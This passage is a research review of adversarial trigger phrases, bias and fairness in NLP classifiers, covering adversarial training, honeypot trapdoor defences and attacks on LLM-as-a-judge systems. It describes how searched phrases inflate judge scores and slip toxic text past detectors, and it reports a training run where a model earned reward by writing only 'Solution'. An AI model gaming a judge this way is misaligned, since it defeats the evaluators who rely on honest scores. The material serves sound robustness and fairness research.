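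Comparing logits with and without the trigger would show how much of an improvement is of this kind, which average scores cannot show. The same problem applies to *Nationality Bias in Text Generation*, in which Venkit, Gautam and colleagues (2023) had GPT-2 write stories about people of different nationalities. The model was significantly biased against countries with fewer internet users, and adversarial triggers reduced the bias. However, they scored the stories by sentiment, which a cheerful phrase could raise for every country.

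Adding a fixed phrase to the start of every text would have a similar effect to moving the classifier's threshold. If the phrase lowered all toxicity scores, the classifier would flag fewer harmless comments about gay people but miss more abuse.

In *ROBBIE*, Esiobu, Tan and colleagues (2023) tested triggers on a wider range of prompts and compared them with other ways to reduce bias. One of these, self-debiasing, lowers the probability of words that the model itself would use in biased text. The table gives results for the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The first three columns of figures show the percentage of its texts that were toxic or showed negative regard. The last three show the percentage of groups for which that rate might be above the average for all prompts.

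| Prompts | Negative text, no remedy | Trigger | Self-debiasing | Groups above average, no remedy | Trigger | Self-debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 72.0 | 68.0 | 44.0 |
| ToxiGen | 11.9 | 17.2 | 6.3 | 71.4 | 57.1 | 64.3 |
| Online comments | 17.7 | 17.0 | 10.4 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 70.8 |
| Regard templates | 25.1 | 18.2 | 18.5 | 66.7 | 50.0 | 66.7 |
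| Regard templates, more groups | 18.5 | 20.1 | 13.9 | 66.8 | 61.1 | 64.0 |

The trigger did best on the regard templates, which resemble the prompts that Sheng and colleagues used in their search. But when Esiobu and colleagues filled the same templates with hundreds of other identity terms, the trigger slightly increased the amount of negative text. Its benefit therefore did not extend to groups in general, even when the wording was similar to that used in the search.

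On ToxiGen, fewer groups were above the average with the trigger, but toxic text rose from 11.9% to 17.2%. The groups were treated more equally partly because the average got worse. Some of the improvements are also small in absolute terms. The percentages for the regard templates are consistent with only six groups, in which case a fall from 66.7% to 50% is a change in one group. Human raters confirmed that the trigger reduced bias, but all the remedies involved some trade-off in text quality.

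Self-debiasing worked better on this model, reducing negative text on every set of prompts. It worked poorly on BlenderBot 3, a chatbot with 175 billion parameters, where written instructions reduced negative text more. Esiobu and colleagues did not report trigger results for that model.

### From cue words to neurons

A newer approach uses the search only to find out where in the model the bias arises. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bi-directional Bias Attribution*, look for stereotype cues, which are words that make a model guess a person's group, and then alter the neurons responsible. Users' prompts stay as they are, and the model needs no retraining. The method works as follows:

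1. Ask GPT-4 for adjectives and nouns that may carry stereotypes. Put each into sentences such as "The gender of this sensitive person is" and record the probabilities that the model gives to "male" and "female".
2. Calculate the entropy H of the average probabilities, with the formula that Attanasio and colleagues applied to attention weights. Keep the words with the lowest values, which make the model most confident about the group.
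3. Raise each neuron feeding the model's final layer from zero to its normal value in 20 steps. At each step, measure the gradient of 1/H with respect to the neuron. The neuron's score is its normal value times the average gradient, so a high score means that it contributes a lot to the model's confidence.
4. Fix the neurons with the highest scores at a constant value.

This version is called forward attribution because it goes from the cue to the group. In backward attribution, the model is given the group and selects a cue. Backward attribution replaces 1/H with the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predictions for the different groups, the same measure that Auto-Debias uses.

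For Llama 3.1, the strongest adjectives for gender were "gentle", "nurturing", "sensitive", "soft" and "sweet". For nationality, they included "warmongering" and "primitive".

The researchers tested two small models from 2024, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. On StereoSet's gender questions, Llama 3.1 chose the stereotype 77.3% of the time before the change, 68.8% after forward attribution and 69.8% after backward attribution. After the change, it still almost always preferred meaningful completions to nonsense. This is a real improvement, but the model still favoured stereotypes by more than two to one.

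Auto-Debias, designed for masked models, did not help Llama 3.1 on StereoSet. It raised the rate for gender to 79.7% and for religion from 56.9% to 70.1%.

BBQ is a set of questions about people from different groups. When the text doesn't give enough information to settle a question, the correct answer is "unknown". Llama 3.1 gave that answer 54.5% of the time before backward attribution and 74.5% after. Its accuracy on questions that the text does answer fell from 91.2% to 89.0%. Telling the model to be fair produced a similar rate of correct "unknown" answers, 75.1%, but lowered accuracy on the other questions to 86.1%.

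The researchers fixed between 10% and 40% of the final layer's inputs, so the method is less precise than the idea of "bias neurons" suggests. Stronger changes reduced bias more but damaged the model. With 40% of the neurons fixed at −2, forward attribution lowered the gender stereotype rate to 46.2%, but the model preferred meaningful completions only 71.1% of the time. Lin and colleagues prove that the change in bias is limited by the size of the change in the model's output. They point out that a model that answered at random would show minimal bias.

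Lin and colleagues may have chosen their settings on the test questions, which would make the reported gains somewhat too high. The scores they published for the chosen settings in this search match their final StereoSet scores for all four kinds of bias. However, they say that they divided the data into validation and test halves, except for religion.

Choosing the right neurons clearly mattered. In a test of whether "he" or "she" refers to someone with a particular job, Llama 3.1 chose the stereotyped pronoun 25.3 percentage points more often than the other. Fixing neurons chosen by forward attribution reduced this gap to 5.1 points, while fixing randomly chosen neurons left it at 25.7. The search for cue words mattered less consistently. Without it, forward attribution left a gap of 15.2 points, but backward attribution reduced the gap to 1.0 with or without the search.

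### Effects on classification

Lin and colleagues also had the models predict people's occupations from short biographies, the task that Yin and colleagues used for their retraining method. The last column of the table combines the gaps between men and women across all occupations, as Yin and colleagues did. All figures are in percentage points.

| Model | Accuracy | Men's biographies | Women's biographies | Gap across occupations |
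|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 72.4 | 69.2 | 76.4 | 28.5 |
| Forward attribution | 73.4 | 69.9 | 77.5 | 26.4 |
| Backward attribution | 71.2 | 71.6 | 70.6 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 | 71.5 | 68.7 | 74.8 | 25.6 |
| Forward attribution | 77.3 | 76.2 | 78.5 | 14.9 |
| Backward attribution | 75.0 | 70.0 | 79.4 | 10.5 |

This is the best evidence that searching for biased phrases can make classification fairer. Although the cues came from general sentences about gender rather than from biographies, the effect carried over to a practical task. In Llama 3.1, backward attribution removed more than three quarters of the gap and lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. However, accuracy on women's biographies fell by nearly 6 points, so the gap narrowed partly because the model did worse for women. Llama 3.2 became more accurate for both sexes. Forward attribution barely reduced the gap in Llama 3.1, although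 it had worked about as well as backward attribution on StereoSet's gender questions, so success on a stereotype test does not reliably predict success in classification.

A second classification test used inference pairs such as "The woman ate a bagel" and "The nurse ate a bagel", for which the correct label is always "neutral". The probability Llama 3.1 gave this label rose from 81.8% to 99.1% with forward attribution and 97.5% with backward attribution. A model that labelled every pair neutral would score 100%, so the result would be stronger evidence of reduced bias if the altered model had also been shown to still recognise entailments and contradictions.

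## Training classifiers to resist trigger phrases, and whether this makes them fairer

Phrases that fool a classifier can also serve as training data. Adversarial training uses them in a loop of three steps:

1. Search for changes to the training texts that make the current classifier err.
2. Give each altered text a label, normally the label of the original.
3. Retrain the classifier on the altered texts, usually mixed with unaltered ones, and search again.

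The search has to start over each time because a classifier that has learned to ignore one phrase may still respond to others. The main weakness is that the altered texts keep their original labels. If a new word reverses a review's meaning, the copied label is wrong, and the classifier learns to ignore evidence it should use. Checking every altered text by hand would be slow, so developers usually use automatic filters or no filter at all.

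### Training on single-word changes

Xu and colleagues designed SP-Defense to counter SP-Attack, which replaces one word of a text with one of the 50 words that flip the most predictions. SP-Defense trains an existing classifier for another 20,000 batches of 32 texts. In half of each batch, it replaces one word per text with the word that a HotFlip-style gradient estimate ranks as most damaging. The other half is a random mix of unaltered texts, texts with a random replacement, and texts with a word typical of another label (at least 2.7 times as frequent there).

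The table shows how often SP-Attack succeeded against BERT classifiers after different kinds of training, and how accurate the classifiers were on ordinary texts. A2T is an earlier gradient-based method of adversarial training. All figures are percentages.

| Task | No defence | Random swaps | A2T | SP-Defense | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, SP-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 82.7 | 66.2 | 62.7 | 33.7 | 93.7 | 94.3 |
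| Film reviews | 93.5 | 84.2 | 69.3 | 61.8 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Film-review sentences | 82.1 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 68.8 | 80.6 | 79.3 |
| Hate speech | 92.1 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 64.4 | 94.5 | 93.7 |

SP-Defense lowers accuracy only a little and works much better than A2T on news and hate speech, but hardly better on film-review sentences. It also reduced the success rates of TextFooler, CLARE and a similar attack, all of which can change several words, in 20 of 24 comparisons.

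After training, the attack still flips nearly two thirds of the hate-speech classifier's correct predictions, because an attacker needs only one word that works. On texts the classifier had not seen, ρ, the share of sentence-word pairs for which swapping the word into the sentence leaves the prediction unchanged, rose from 71.4% to 92.5%, so the share of the vocabulary able to flip an average post fell from 28.6% to 7.5%.

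Part of the resistance is also limited to the training texts. For film reviews, ρ rose from 86.4% to 99.8% on the training texts, but only from 77.2% to 83.1% on new ones.

SP-Defense did not reduce attack success against DistilBERT on film reviews, which was 73.2% before and 73.4% after. The starting figure may be unusually low, because SP-Attack succeeded 20 percentage points less often against the untreated DistilBERT than against BERT, even though DistilBERT was easier to flip as measured by ρ on new reviews.

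### Repeating the loop a hundred times

Arockiaraj and colleagues tried to make a small sentiment classifier resistant to universal triggers. After training it, they searched for triggers that make it label negative reviews positive, put those triggers in front of the training reviews, and retrained it. They repeated this 100 times, which took about two hours.

| Training | Accuracy without triggers | Accuracy with triggers |
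|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Original reviews, plus triggers on 60% of them | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| Original reviews, plus triggers on all of them | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Only reviews with triggers | 0.84 | 0.49 |

The paper's abstract gives an improvement from 0.12 to 0.48, not from 0.03 to 0.49. The 0.12 probably comes from the attack experiments, in which a fluent trigger lowered accuracy on negative reviews to 0.121.

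Even the best classifier was wrong about half of the reviews with triggers. The gain may also be smaller than it looks. Every fraction in the table corresponds to a count out of 428, the number of negative reviews in the test data, so the scores apparently cover only negative reviews. A classifier that had become more likely to predict "negative" for any review would score higher both with and without triggers. Accuracy on positive reviews would show whether this happened. The triggers were always at the front, so the classifier may have learned to give less weight to the first few words.

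### Toxicity detectors

People who attack a toxicity detector usually want abuse to pass as harmless. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2023) built an attack called ToxicTrap that does this. It masks each word of a toxic text to find which words affect the score most. Starting with the most important word, it then tries synonyms and misspellings, such as a letter replaced by a lookalike character, until the detector labels the text harmless. In one example, replacing "idiot" in "The village idiot" with a cruder insult lowered the toxicity score from 93% to under 0.1%. After adversarial training, the detector gave the altered text a score of 87%.

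The researchers retrained a BERT classifier that sorts tweets into harmless, offensive and hateful. ToxicTrap had flipped 72.2% of the toxic tweets that the original classifier labelled correctly. After training on ToxicTrap's own examples, the rate fell to 11.2% and the F1 score averaged over the three labels rose slightly. Training on examples from five other attacks reduced ToxicTrap's success rate further, to 6.1%, although that training included no ToxicTrap examples. This is encouraging, but the attacks probably share many synonyms and misspellings. Training on the five attacks also lowered the average F1 score from 0.73 to 0.69 and average recall from 0.71 to 0.64.

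Some variants of the attack clearly changed a text's correct label. One that used BERT to choose new words replaced a homophobic slur with "wolf" in one text and "traitors" with "members" in another. Retraining on such texts with their original labels would train a detector to treat harmless words as toxic.

ToxicTrap also alters only toxic texts, so retraining on its output adds toxic examples but no harmless ones. If many of these examples mention gay people or Muslims, the classifier could learn to associate those groups more strongly with toxicity. Bespalov and colleagues did not measure false alarms on texts that mention particular groups.

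### Essay graders and a third meaning of bias

Philip and Tashu (2024), in *Phrase-Level Adversarial Training for Mitigating Bias in Neural Network-based Automatic Essay Scoring*, report that their method makes essay scoring more robust and less biased. The method picks the most important sentences in a student's essay, masks a phrase around a keyword in each one, and has a language model fill the gap. To keep the essay's score valid, it compares how likely the new phrase is in essays with that score and in essays with other scores, and keeps the phrase only if the ratio is high enough.

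The table shows how well a grader based on DistilBERT agreed with human scores on four sets of essays, measured by quadratic weighted kappa. This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and it weights a two-point error four times as heavily as a one-point error.

| Grader and test essays | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Set 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary grader, original essays | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
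| Ordinary grader, altered essays included | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Retrained grader, altered essays included | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.91 |

Retraining clearly helped on test sets that contain altered essays. It is less clear whether the retrained grader is better on ordinary essays, because Philip and Tashu tested it only on the mixed sets. They also made more altered copies of essays with rare scores, which spread the scores out more, and this tends to raise kappa.

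The study uses "bias" to mean that a grader's predictions lean towards the kinds of essay most common in its training data. This differs from relying on irrelevant words and from treating groups unequally. The study does not measure this bias separately. Its only outcome is overall agreement with human graders, and it does not compare this agreement between common and rare scores, or between students of different sexes, races or first languages. It is therefore evidence about robustness, but not about fairness to students.

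### Catching phrases at run time

Developers can also leave the classifier unchanged and check each incoming text. A fluency filter does this with a language model. Suppose a review has a perplexity of 900 with "zoning tapping fiennes" in front and 120 without it. The filter can reject the review because its perplexity is too high, or delete the words whose removal lowers it most. Xu and colleagues point out that filtering slows every prediction, while retraining does not.

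Fluent triggers weaken this defence because the attacker can optimise for low perplexity, and perplexity is what the filter measures. Arockiaraj and colleagues penalised high-perplexity triggers for this reason, but did not test their phrases against a filter. They measured the perplexity of the trigger alone, so a filter that scores the whole text might still detect the abrupt join between "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and the sentence after it.

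Honeypots work differently, by giving the attacker's search something false to find. Le, Park and Lee (2020), in *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, describe a defence against universal triggers with three steps:

1. For each label, choose one or more words as trapdoors. To protect the label "positive", the defender might choose "queen gambit".
2. Add the trapdoors to some negative training texts, label these texts positive, and train the classifier on them along with the ordinary data.
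3. Train a second network, the detector, to recognise texts with trapdoors from the numbers in the classifier's last layer.

The defender has in effect planted a backdoor. An attacker who uses gradients to search for a trigger tends to find the trapdoor or a word with a similar effect. Because that word may not be one the defender chose, the detector checks the classifier's internal activations instead of just looking for the chosen words.

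Against attackers who did not know about the trapdoors, the method detected up to 99% of triggers and usually wrongly flagged less than 2% of ordinary texts. But if only one text in 1,000 contains a trigger, a detector that catches 99% of triggers and wrongly flags 1% of other texts raises about ten false alarms for every attack it catches.

Using several trapdoors per label makes the defense harder to evade. When the attacker skipped the 20 best candidates at each step of the search, a BERT sentiment classifier detected 1.6% of attacks with one trapdoor per label and 89.4% with five. Attackers who knew that trapdoors existed could train their own copy of the detector to avoid them. This reduced detection to nearly zero when there was one trapdoor, but detection stayed above 98% with ten or more. Attackers who had the real detector could search for triggers it missed, which sharply reduced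 detection regardless of the number of trapdoors. *Bypassing DARCY Defense* (2024) presents a later attack designed to produce triggers that the detector cannot distinguish from ordinary text.

Le and colleagues also tested a simpler defence, which sometimes did better than trapdoors. They attacked their own classifier several times and trained a detector on the triggers they found. Against attackers who skipped the best candidates, this detector caught 95.2% of triggers for BERT on one set of film reviews, while five trapdoors caught 85.3%. Both defences depend on the attacker using a similar search, so neither has an obvious advantage against a word chosen by intuition, such as "love", which Gröndahl and colleagues used.

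### Tweets from Chicago

None of these defences was designed to make classifiers treat groups more equally. Teaching a classifier to ignore irrelevant words might still have that effect, because group names are often among those words. *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studies a case where errors from relying on irrelevant words could do serious harm.

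The researchers studied a classifier that labels tweets from gang-involved young people in Chicago as aggression, loss or other. It was meant to help outreach workers intervene before grief led to retaliation. Wrongly labelling a tweet as aggression could contribute to criminalising young black and Latino people, who the researchers say are already over-criminalised.

To find out which words the classifier relied on, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn and recorded how far the aggression score fell. Curses and words like "dead" mattered, as expected, but so did "a" and "on". Among the 419 tweets the classifier labelled aggressive, "a" was one of the two most influential words in 15 of the 32 cases where it appeared, and "on" in 24 of 51. The researchers estimate that the classifier relied heavily on such words more than 10% of the time.

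They then asked experts to mark the smallest set of words that made each tweet aggressive. They used these marks, called rationales, to train a new classifier. It is an LSTM that gives each word an attention weight. If the experts marked d words, the target weight is 1/d for each marked word and zero for the others. The training loss is

classification loss + 4 × KL(A* ‖ A),

where A* is the target, A is the classifier's attention, and KL is the same measure of difference that appears in the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose the experts marked two words, so each has a target of 0.5. If the classifier gives each of them a weight of 0.1, KL is ln 5 = 1.61 and the penalty is 6.4. If it gives each 0.4, the penalty falls to 0.9.

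The researchers inserted a harmless word into every tweet where it was most natural according to a language model, and kept the 800 most natural results. The table shows how many of these had their predicted label change from non-aggression to aggression, averaged over repeated training runs. The original classifier is a convolutional network (CNN), so the LSTM trained without rationales is the better comparison for measuring the effect of the rationales.

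| Inserted word | Original CNN | LSTM without rationales | LSTM with rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 26.6 | 16.2 | 13.5 |
| on | 36.0 | 40.3 | 23.2 |
| da | 8.5 | 21.5 | 12.4 |
| into | 21.7 | 26.9 | 10.3 |
| of | 19.2 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| that | 7.5 | 13.1 | 9.0 |
| u | 6.8 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| basically | 3.6 | 7.4 | 4.2 |
| yea | 3.0 | 13.6 | 8.0 |

The two classifiers had nearly equal macro F1 scores, averaged over the three labels, at 69.4 for the original and 69.8 for the one with rationales. An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed that they respond differently to "on".

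The new classifier was worse than the original for "da", "that", "u", "basically" and "yea". But it flipped fewer tweets than the LSTM without rationales for all 18 words and symbols tested, so the rationales helped. The worse results for those five words seem to come from the change of architecture. They still matter in practice, especially for informal spellings such as "da" and "u", which are part of how these young people write.

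The inserted words were plausible but noticeable. Experts judged 7 of 18 altered tweets natural, 8 awkward and 3 nonsensical, compared with 14 natural, 1 awkward and 3 nonsensical among 18 real tweets. The language in these tweets differs so much from standard English that the researchers had to train their own language model, so a fluency filter built for standard English could easily reject unaltered tweets too.

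Zhong and colleagues use "bias" to mean reliance on irrelevant words, here "a" and "on". Reducing it should prevent some false accusations of aggression, but the experiment did not compare groups, since all the tweets come from one community. An insertion test also does not measure how often the classifier wrongly labels real tweets as aggressive. The F1 score for aggression rose from 41.3 to only 43.0 with rationales, so many errors remained. The experts also later doubted 39 of the 329 aggression labels, and a classifier that resists inserted words can still learn labeling mistakes.

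A later study, *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), also trained hate-speech classifiers on words that people had marked as rationales, and added a fairness objective. Its classifier was more accurate than ordinary BERT and RoBERTa models, so training with rationales need not reduce accuracy.

### A direct test

In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?*, Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to withstand synonym swaps and then measured gaps between groups. They used certified methods, which aim to guarantee that no permitted combination of swaps changes the label.

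The researchers trained a small CNN with interval bound propagation. This method calculates the range that each number in a word's embedding could take if any permitted synonym replaced the word, then passes these ranges through the network. For example, if one number lies between 0.2 and 0.6 and another between −0.1 and 0.3, a neuron that multiplies them by 2 and −1 and adds the results outputs a value between 0.1 and 1.3. The ranges at the end of the network give an upper limit on the loss, and training reduces a weighted sum of this limit and the ordinary loss. For BERT, they used a method that trains on random synonym swaps.

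The permitted swaps generally did not change which group a text referred to. For example, "girls" and "women" could replace "girl", but "boy" could not. In further runs, the researchers added swaps between groups, such as "he" for "she".

For toxicity, the gap in the table adds two sums like those Dixon and colleagues used, one for how often the classifier flagged harmless comments and one for how often it caught toxic ones. For predicting occupations from biographies, the gap compares only how often the classifier correctly identified an occupation for men and for women. Performance is AUC for toxicity and accuracy for occupations.

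| Task and classifier | Gap, ordinary | Gap, robust | Gap, robust with gender swaps | Performance, ordinary | Performance, robust | Performance, robust with gender swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, CNN | 0.508 | 0.184 | 0.237 | 0.957 | 0.913 | 0.947 |
| Toxicity, BERT | 0.553 | 0.286 | 0.347 | 0.914 | 0.918 | 0.968 |
| Occupations, CNN | 0.131 | 0.127 | 0.104 | 0.787 | 0.743 | 0.749 |
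| Occupations, BERT | 0.148 | 0.134 | 0.097 | 0.796 | 0.744 | 0.761 |

In toxicity classification, robustness training reduced the gaps by about half or more, even without gender swaps. In occupation classification, it barely reduced them and lowered accuracy by about 5 points. Removing the gender direction from the CNN's word embeddings gave a better tradeoff on that task, with a gap of 0.106 and an accuracy of 0.767.

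The large improvement for the CNN on toxicity may overstate how much fairer the classifier became. The sum of its differences in how often harmless comments were flagged fell from 0.197 to 0.005, even though the sum covers several genders and sexual orientations. Differences this small could arise simply because the classifier now flagged hardly any harmless comments about anyone, perhaps because it flagged fewer comments in general. Publishing the error rates for each group would show whether this happened.

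This objection applies less to the BERT result because AUC did not fall. However, ordinary BERT had a lower AUC than the much smaller CNN, which is unusual and suggests that BERT was not trained well. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from better training in general.

Adding gender swaps to robustness training narrowed the gap for occupations but widened it for toxicity. The researchers suggest that the toxicity gap widened because the swaps covered only male and female words, while the toxicity measure also covered transgender people and sexual orientation. Another possible explanation is that the classifier trained with gender swaps flagged more comments, since its AUC was higher.

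The researchers also examined which words influenced the predictions. In 488 comments that the ordinary CNN had wrongly flagged and the robust one had not, they counted the gendered words among the five most influential words in each comment. The total fell from 37 for the ordinary CNN to 23 for the robust one. This fits the idea that robustness training weakens the influence of irrelevant words. But the sample included only comments on which the robust CNN had done better, so the drop probably overstates the general effect.

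Combining robustness training with methods for reducing bias gave mixed results. For the CNN toxicity classifier, weighting training comments to balance the groups lowered the gap slightly further, to 0.165, but AUC fell to 0.889. Two other combinations had gaps of 0.459 and 0.473, much larger than with robustness training alone.

### Newer evidence

More recent work gives reasons to doubt that robustness usually brings fairness. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025), which covers machine learning in general, cites evidence that adversarial training widens differences in accuracy between classes, and that training for fairness makes a model easier to attack. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) also warns that adversarial training can make unfairness worse, but its example, hate-speech detectors that misjudge African-American English, does not test adversarial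 training.

By contrast, *Language Models That Walk the Talk* (2025) reports that adversarially trained models score better on a formal measure of fairness. The measure relies on proofs that a prediction stays the same when words change slightly, so training for robustness can be expected to improve it.

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) examined whether a defence protects groups equally. They attacked toxicity classifiers by swapping tokens, then looked for the attention heads that contributed most to the errors. Attention heads are the parallel components BERT uses to draw on context. A head can be switched off without retraining by setting its output to zero.

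On Wikipedia comments, the attack changed BERT's predictions on 67.9% of the texts and RoBERTa's on 32.6%. The researchers then measured accuracy on the altered texts. Accuracy started near zero because most of these texts were successful attacks. Switching off one attention head raised it by 50.5 points for BERT and 70.4 points for RoBERTa.

These gains look better than they are because the attacked sample contained few toxic comments. At least 88% of BERT's altered texts were harmless. The researchers found that the heads detect toxicity, so switching one off pushes predictions back towards "harmless", which is usually the right answer in this sample. The abstract reports that accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points, but switching off the same RoBERTa head lowered accuracy by 11.6 points on a test with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments.

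The benefit also differed between groups. After the researchers switched off two attention heads in BERT, accuracy on altered comments rose by 90.0 percentage points for comments about Hindus and 81.8 for Buddhists, but by only 49.7 for black people and 50.0 for bisexual people. Some groups may have had very few comments, and the differences may partly reflect how many of each group's comments were toxic. The results still show that an average can hide weak protection for particular groups.

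Training directly on texts with swapped group names does not always help either. In *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, this training narrowed the differences between groups for harmless texts but widened them for toxic ones. On short template sentences, the retrained models were as fair as the ordinary model for age but less fair for every other category.

The problem also persists in much newer models. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* reports that changing only the group's name changed the classification of 0.9% to 10.5% of hateful templates, depending on the language model. A group's name can therefore act like a single-word attack on these models, even when nobody intends one.

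### When the two goals agree and when they part

Suppose a toxicity classifier gives a harmless comment about group A a logit of −1.0 and the same comment about group B a logit of −0.2. Their toxicity probabilities are 0.27 and 0.45, so neither is flagged at a threshold of 0.5. Adding an irrelevant phrase that raises both logits by 0.6 brings them to −0.4 and 0.4, and only the comment about group B is flagged.

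| Classifier | Group A, no phrase | Group B, no phrase | Group A, with phrase | Group B, with phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.4 |
| Trained to resist the phrase | −1.0 | −0.2 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| Trained to treat the names equally | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Trained for both | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |

Training that lowers the phrase's weight to 0.1 prevents the error, and group B benefits because its comments were closer to the threshold. But the difference of 0.8 between the names remains, and an attacker could exploit it with another phrase. Training only for equal treatment could instead give both comments a logit of −0.4, which removes the difference, but the phrase now gets both comments flagged. Fairness training can therefore make a classifier easier to attack.

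Training a classifier to resist altered texts most clearly makes it fairer when the alterations swap group names and leave the correct labels unchanged. Logit pairing, for example, penalises a classifier when its output changes after such a swap. Training can also improve both robustness and fairness by reducing the influence of irrelevant words in general, which may explain part of Pruksachatkun and colleagues' results on toxicity.

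Training a classifier to resist trigger phrases can fail to make it fairer when the search for phrases omits the names of groups, when it adds mostly toxic examples about one group, or when the labels are unfair. If labellers mistook ordinary expressions in a dialect for abuse, adversarial training would make the classifier repeat that mistake more consistently. Training can also fail to improve fairness when the name of a group does affect the label, as in Garg and colleagues' example of "That's so gay".

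Developers who want a classifier to resist trigger phrases and treat groups fairly need to measure both attack success and ordinary error rates for each group. Attack success on toxic comments shows which groups an attacker can most easily target with abuse that goes undetected, while attack success on harmless comments shows whose comments are easiest to get removed by adding an irrelevant phrase.

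## Phrases that sway language models used as classifiers and judges

Most of the classifiers in these experiments can do only the task their developers trained them for, but a general language model can do many. A developer sends the model a text with a question such as "Is this news item about sport?", and the model returns a label. For a new task, the developer only has to change the question. Language models also work as judge models, which score the quality of a text, choose the better of two texts or decide whether an answer is correct. Developers use them to compare chatbots, mark written exams and reward other models during training.

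A universal trigger is potentially more useful against a general-purpose language model than against a single-task classifier. An attacker who finds a phrase like "zoning tapping fiennes" on a sentiment classifier can use it only against sentiment classifiers. A phrase that changes a general model's answer to one question might also change its answers to others, since the same weights produce all of them.

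### Inflating a judge's scores

Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, searched for short phrases that raise a judge's score for any text they follow. They tested two kinds of judging. In absolute scoring, the judge gives a text a mark from 1 to 5. Where the researchers could see the probability P(k) of each mark k, they took the weighted average:

score = Σ k P(k).

A judge that gives a summary a 3 with probability 0.6 and a 4 with probability 0.4 therefore scores it 3.4.

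In comparative assessment, the judge sees two texts and decides which is better. Judges often favour whichever text is in a certain position, so the researchers asked twice, with the order reversed. If F(A, B) is the probability that the judge prefers the first text of a pair, the probability that A is better is

p = ½ [F(A, B) + 1 − F(B, A)].

With F(A, B) = 0.7 and F(B, A) = 0.4, for example, p is 0.65.

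The search needs no gradients:

1. Take a small set of texts, here 40 summaries of news articles or 24 chatbot replies.
2. Add each word from an English word list to the end of every text, and record the judge's average score.
3. Keep the word with the highest average, then repeat the process to choose the next word, up to four words.

This takes many queries, so the researchers ran it on a small surrogate judge, Google's FlanT5-xl, which has 3 billion parameters and is free to download. They then tried the phrases on larger judges.

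Absolute scoring failed almost completely on the surrogate. Adding four words to summaries raised their average overall score from 3.73 to 4.74, and a summary with the phrase nearly always ranked first among the 16 for its article (average rank 1.03). The phrases consist mostly of rare words of praise, such as "superexcellently". These words can't make a summary more accurate and should make it less fluent, so the higher scores are clearly errors. A changed prediction is harder to call an error when an insult is added before a film review, because the insult may change the review's sentiment.

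Judges were much harder to fool when they compared two texts. Phrases found by the same kind of search raised a summary's average chance of winning from 50% to only 51.3% for overall quality and 57.1% for factual consistency. Raina and colleagues suggest that this is because the phrase has to push the judge towards the first text in one order and towards the second in the other. But when they kept the altered text in the same position throughout and searched again, the judge was at most slightly easier to fool, so most of the protection must come from something else. Having a real competing text to compare against may help.

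Judges that compare responses can also be manipulated. Liu and colleagues, who ran the experiments on the commercial model Jev, cite a 2024 attack that uses optimised text to make a judge choose the attacker's response.

The table shows how well the four-word phrases for overall quality transferred from the surrogate to other judges.

| Judge | Summaries, no phrase | Summaries, with phrase | Chatbot replies, no phrase | Chatbot replies, with phrase |
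|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-xl (surrogate) | 3.73 | 4.74 | 2.93 | 4.63 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 3.74 | 4.44 | 2.32 | 3.09 |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 1.92 | 1.83 | 1.57 | 1.61 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.57 | 2.36 |

According to the paper's abstract, transferred phrases can produce maximum scores whatever the text, but the transfer results are more mixed. The phrases worked on Llama 2, hardly affected Mistral and slightly lowered GPT-3.5's scores. A shorter phrase did better on GPT-3.5. The first three words raised the score for replies from 2.57 to 3.61, but the fourth word undid the gain. Raina and colleagues suspect that longer phrases fit the surrogate too closely. An attacker who can't see the target's scores would not know how many words to use.

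A phrase can move a reply to the top of a ranking without giving it a high score. With Llama 2 as the judge, replies with the phrase scored only 3.09 on average but had an average rank of 1.09 out of six, because the unaltered replies all had similar scores. A rise of less than one point is enough if the judge's task is to pick the best reply.

### Passing an answer that contains nothing

The judges in Raina and colleagues' study are now old, but newer ones have failed simpler tests. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this problem when a training run went wrong. They were training a model to solve problems, using a judge that compared each response with a reference answer and output yes, for a reward of 1, or no, for a reward of 0. The responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens because the model had learned to write only an opening such as "Solution"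 or "Thought process:", which the judge kept accepting.

The researchers then tested ten such responses on five sets of questions, three of them in mathematics. Some were solution openings, including the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. Others were a full stop, a comma, a colon or a blank space. None of these can be a correct solution, so the right label is always "incorrect". The instructions for the general-purpose judges also said to reject incomplete or unclear solutions. The table shows how often each judge marked the responses correct.

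| Judge | Average false passes (%) | Highest rate for one response and question set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion parameters | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 12.6 | 31.0 |
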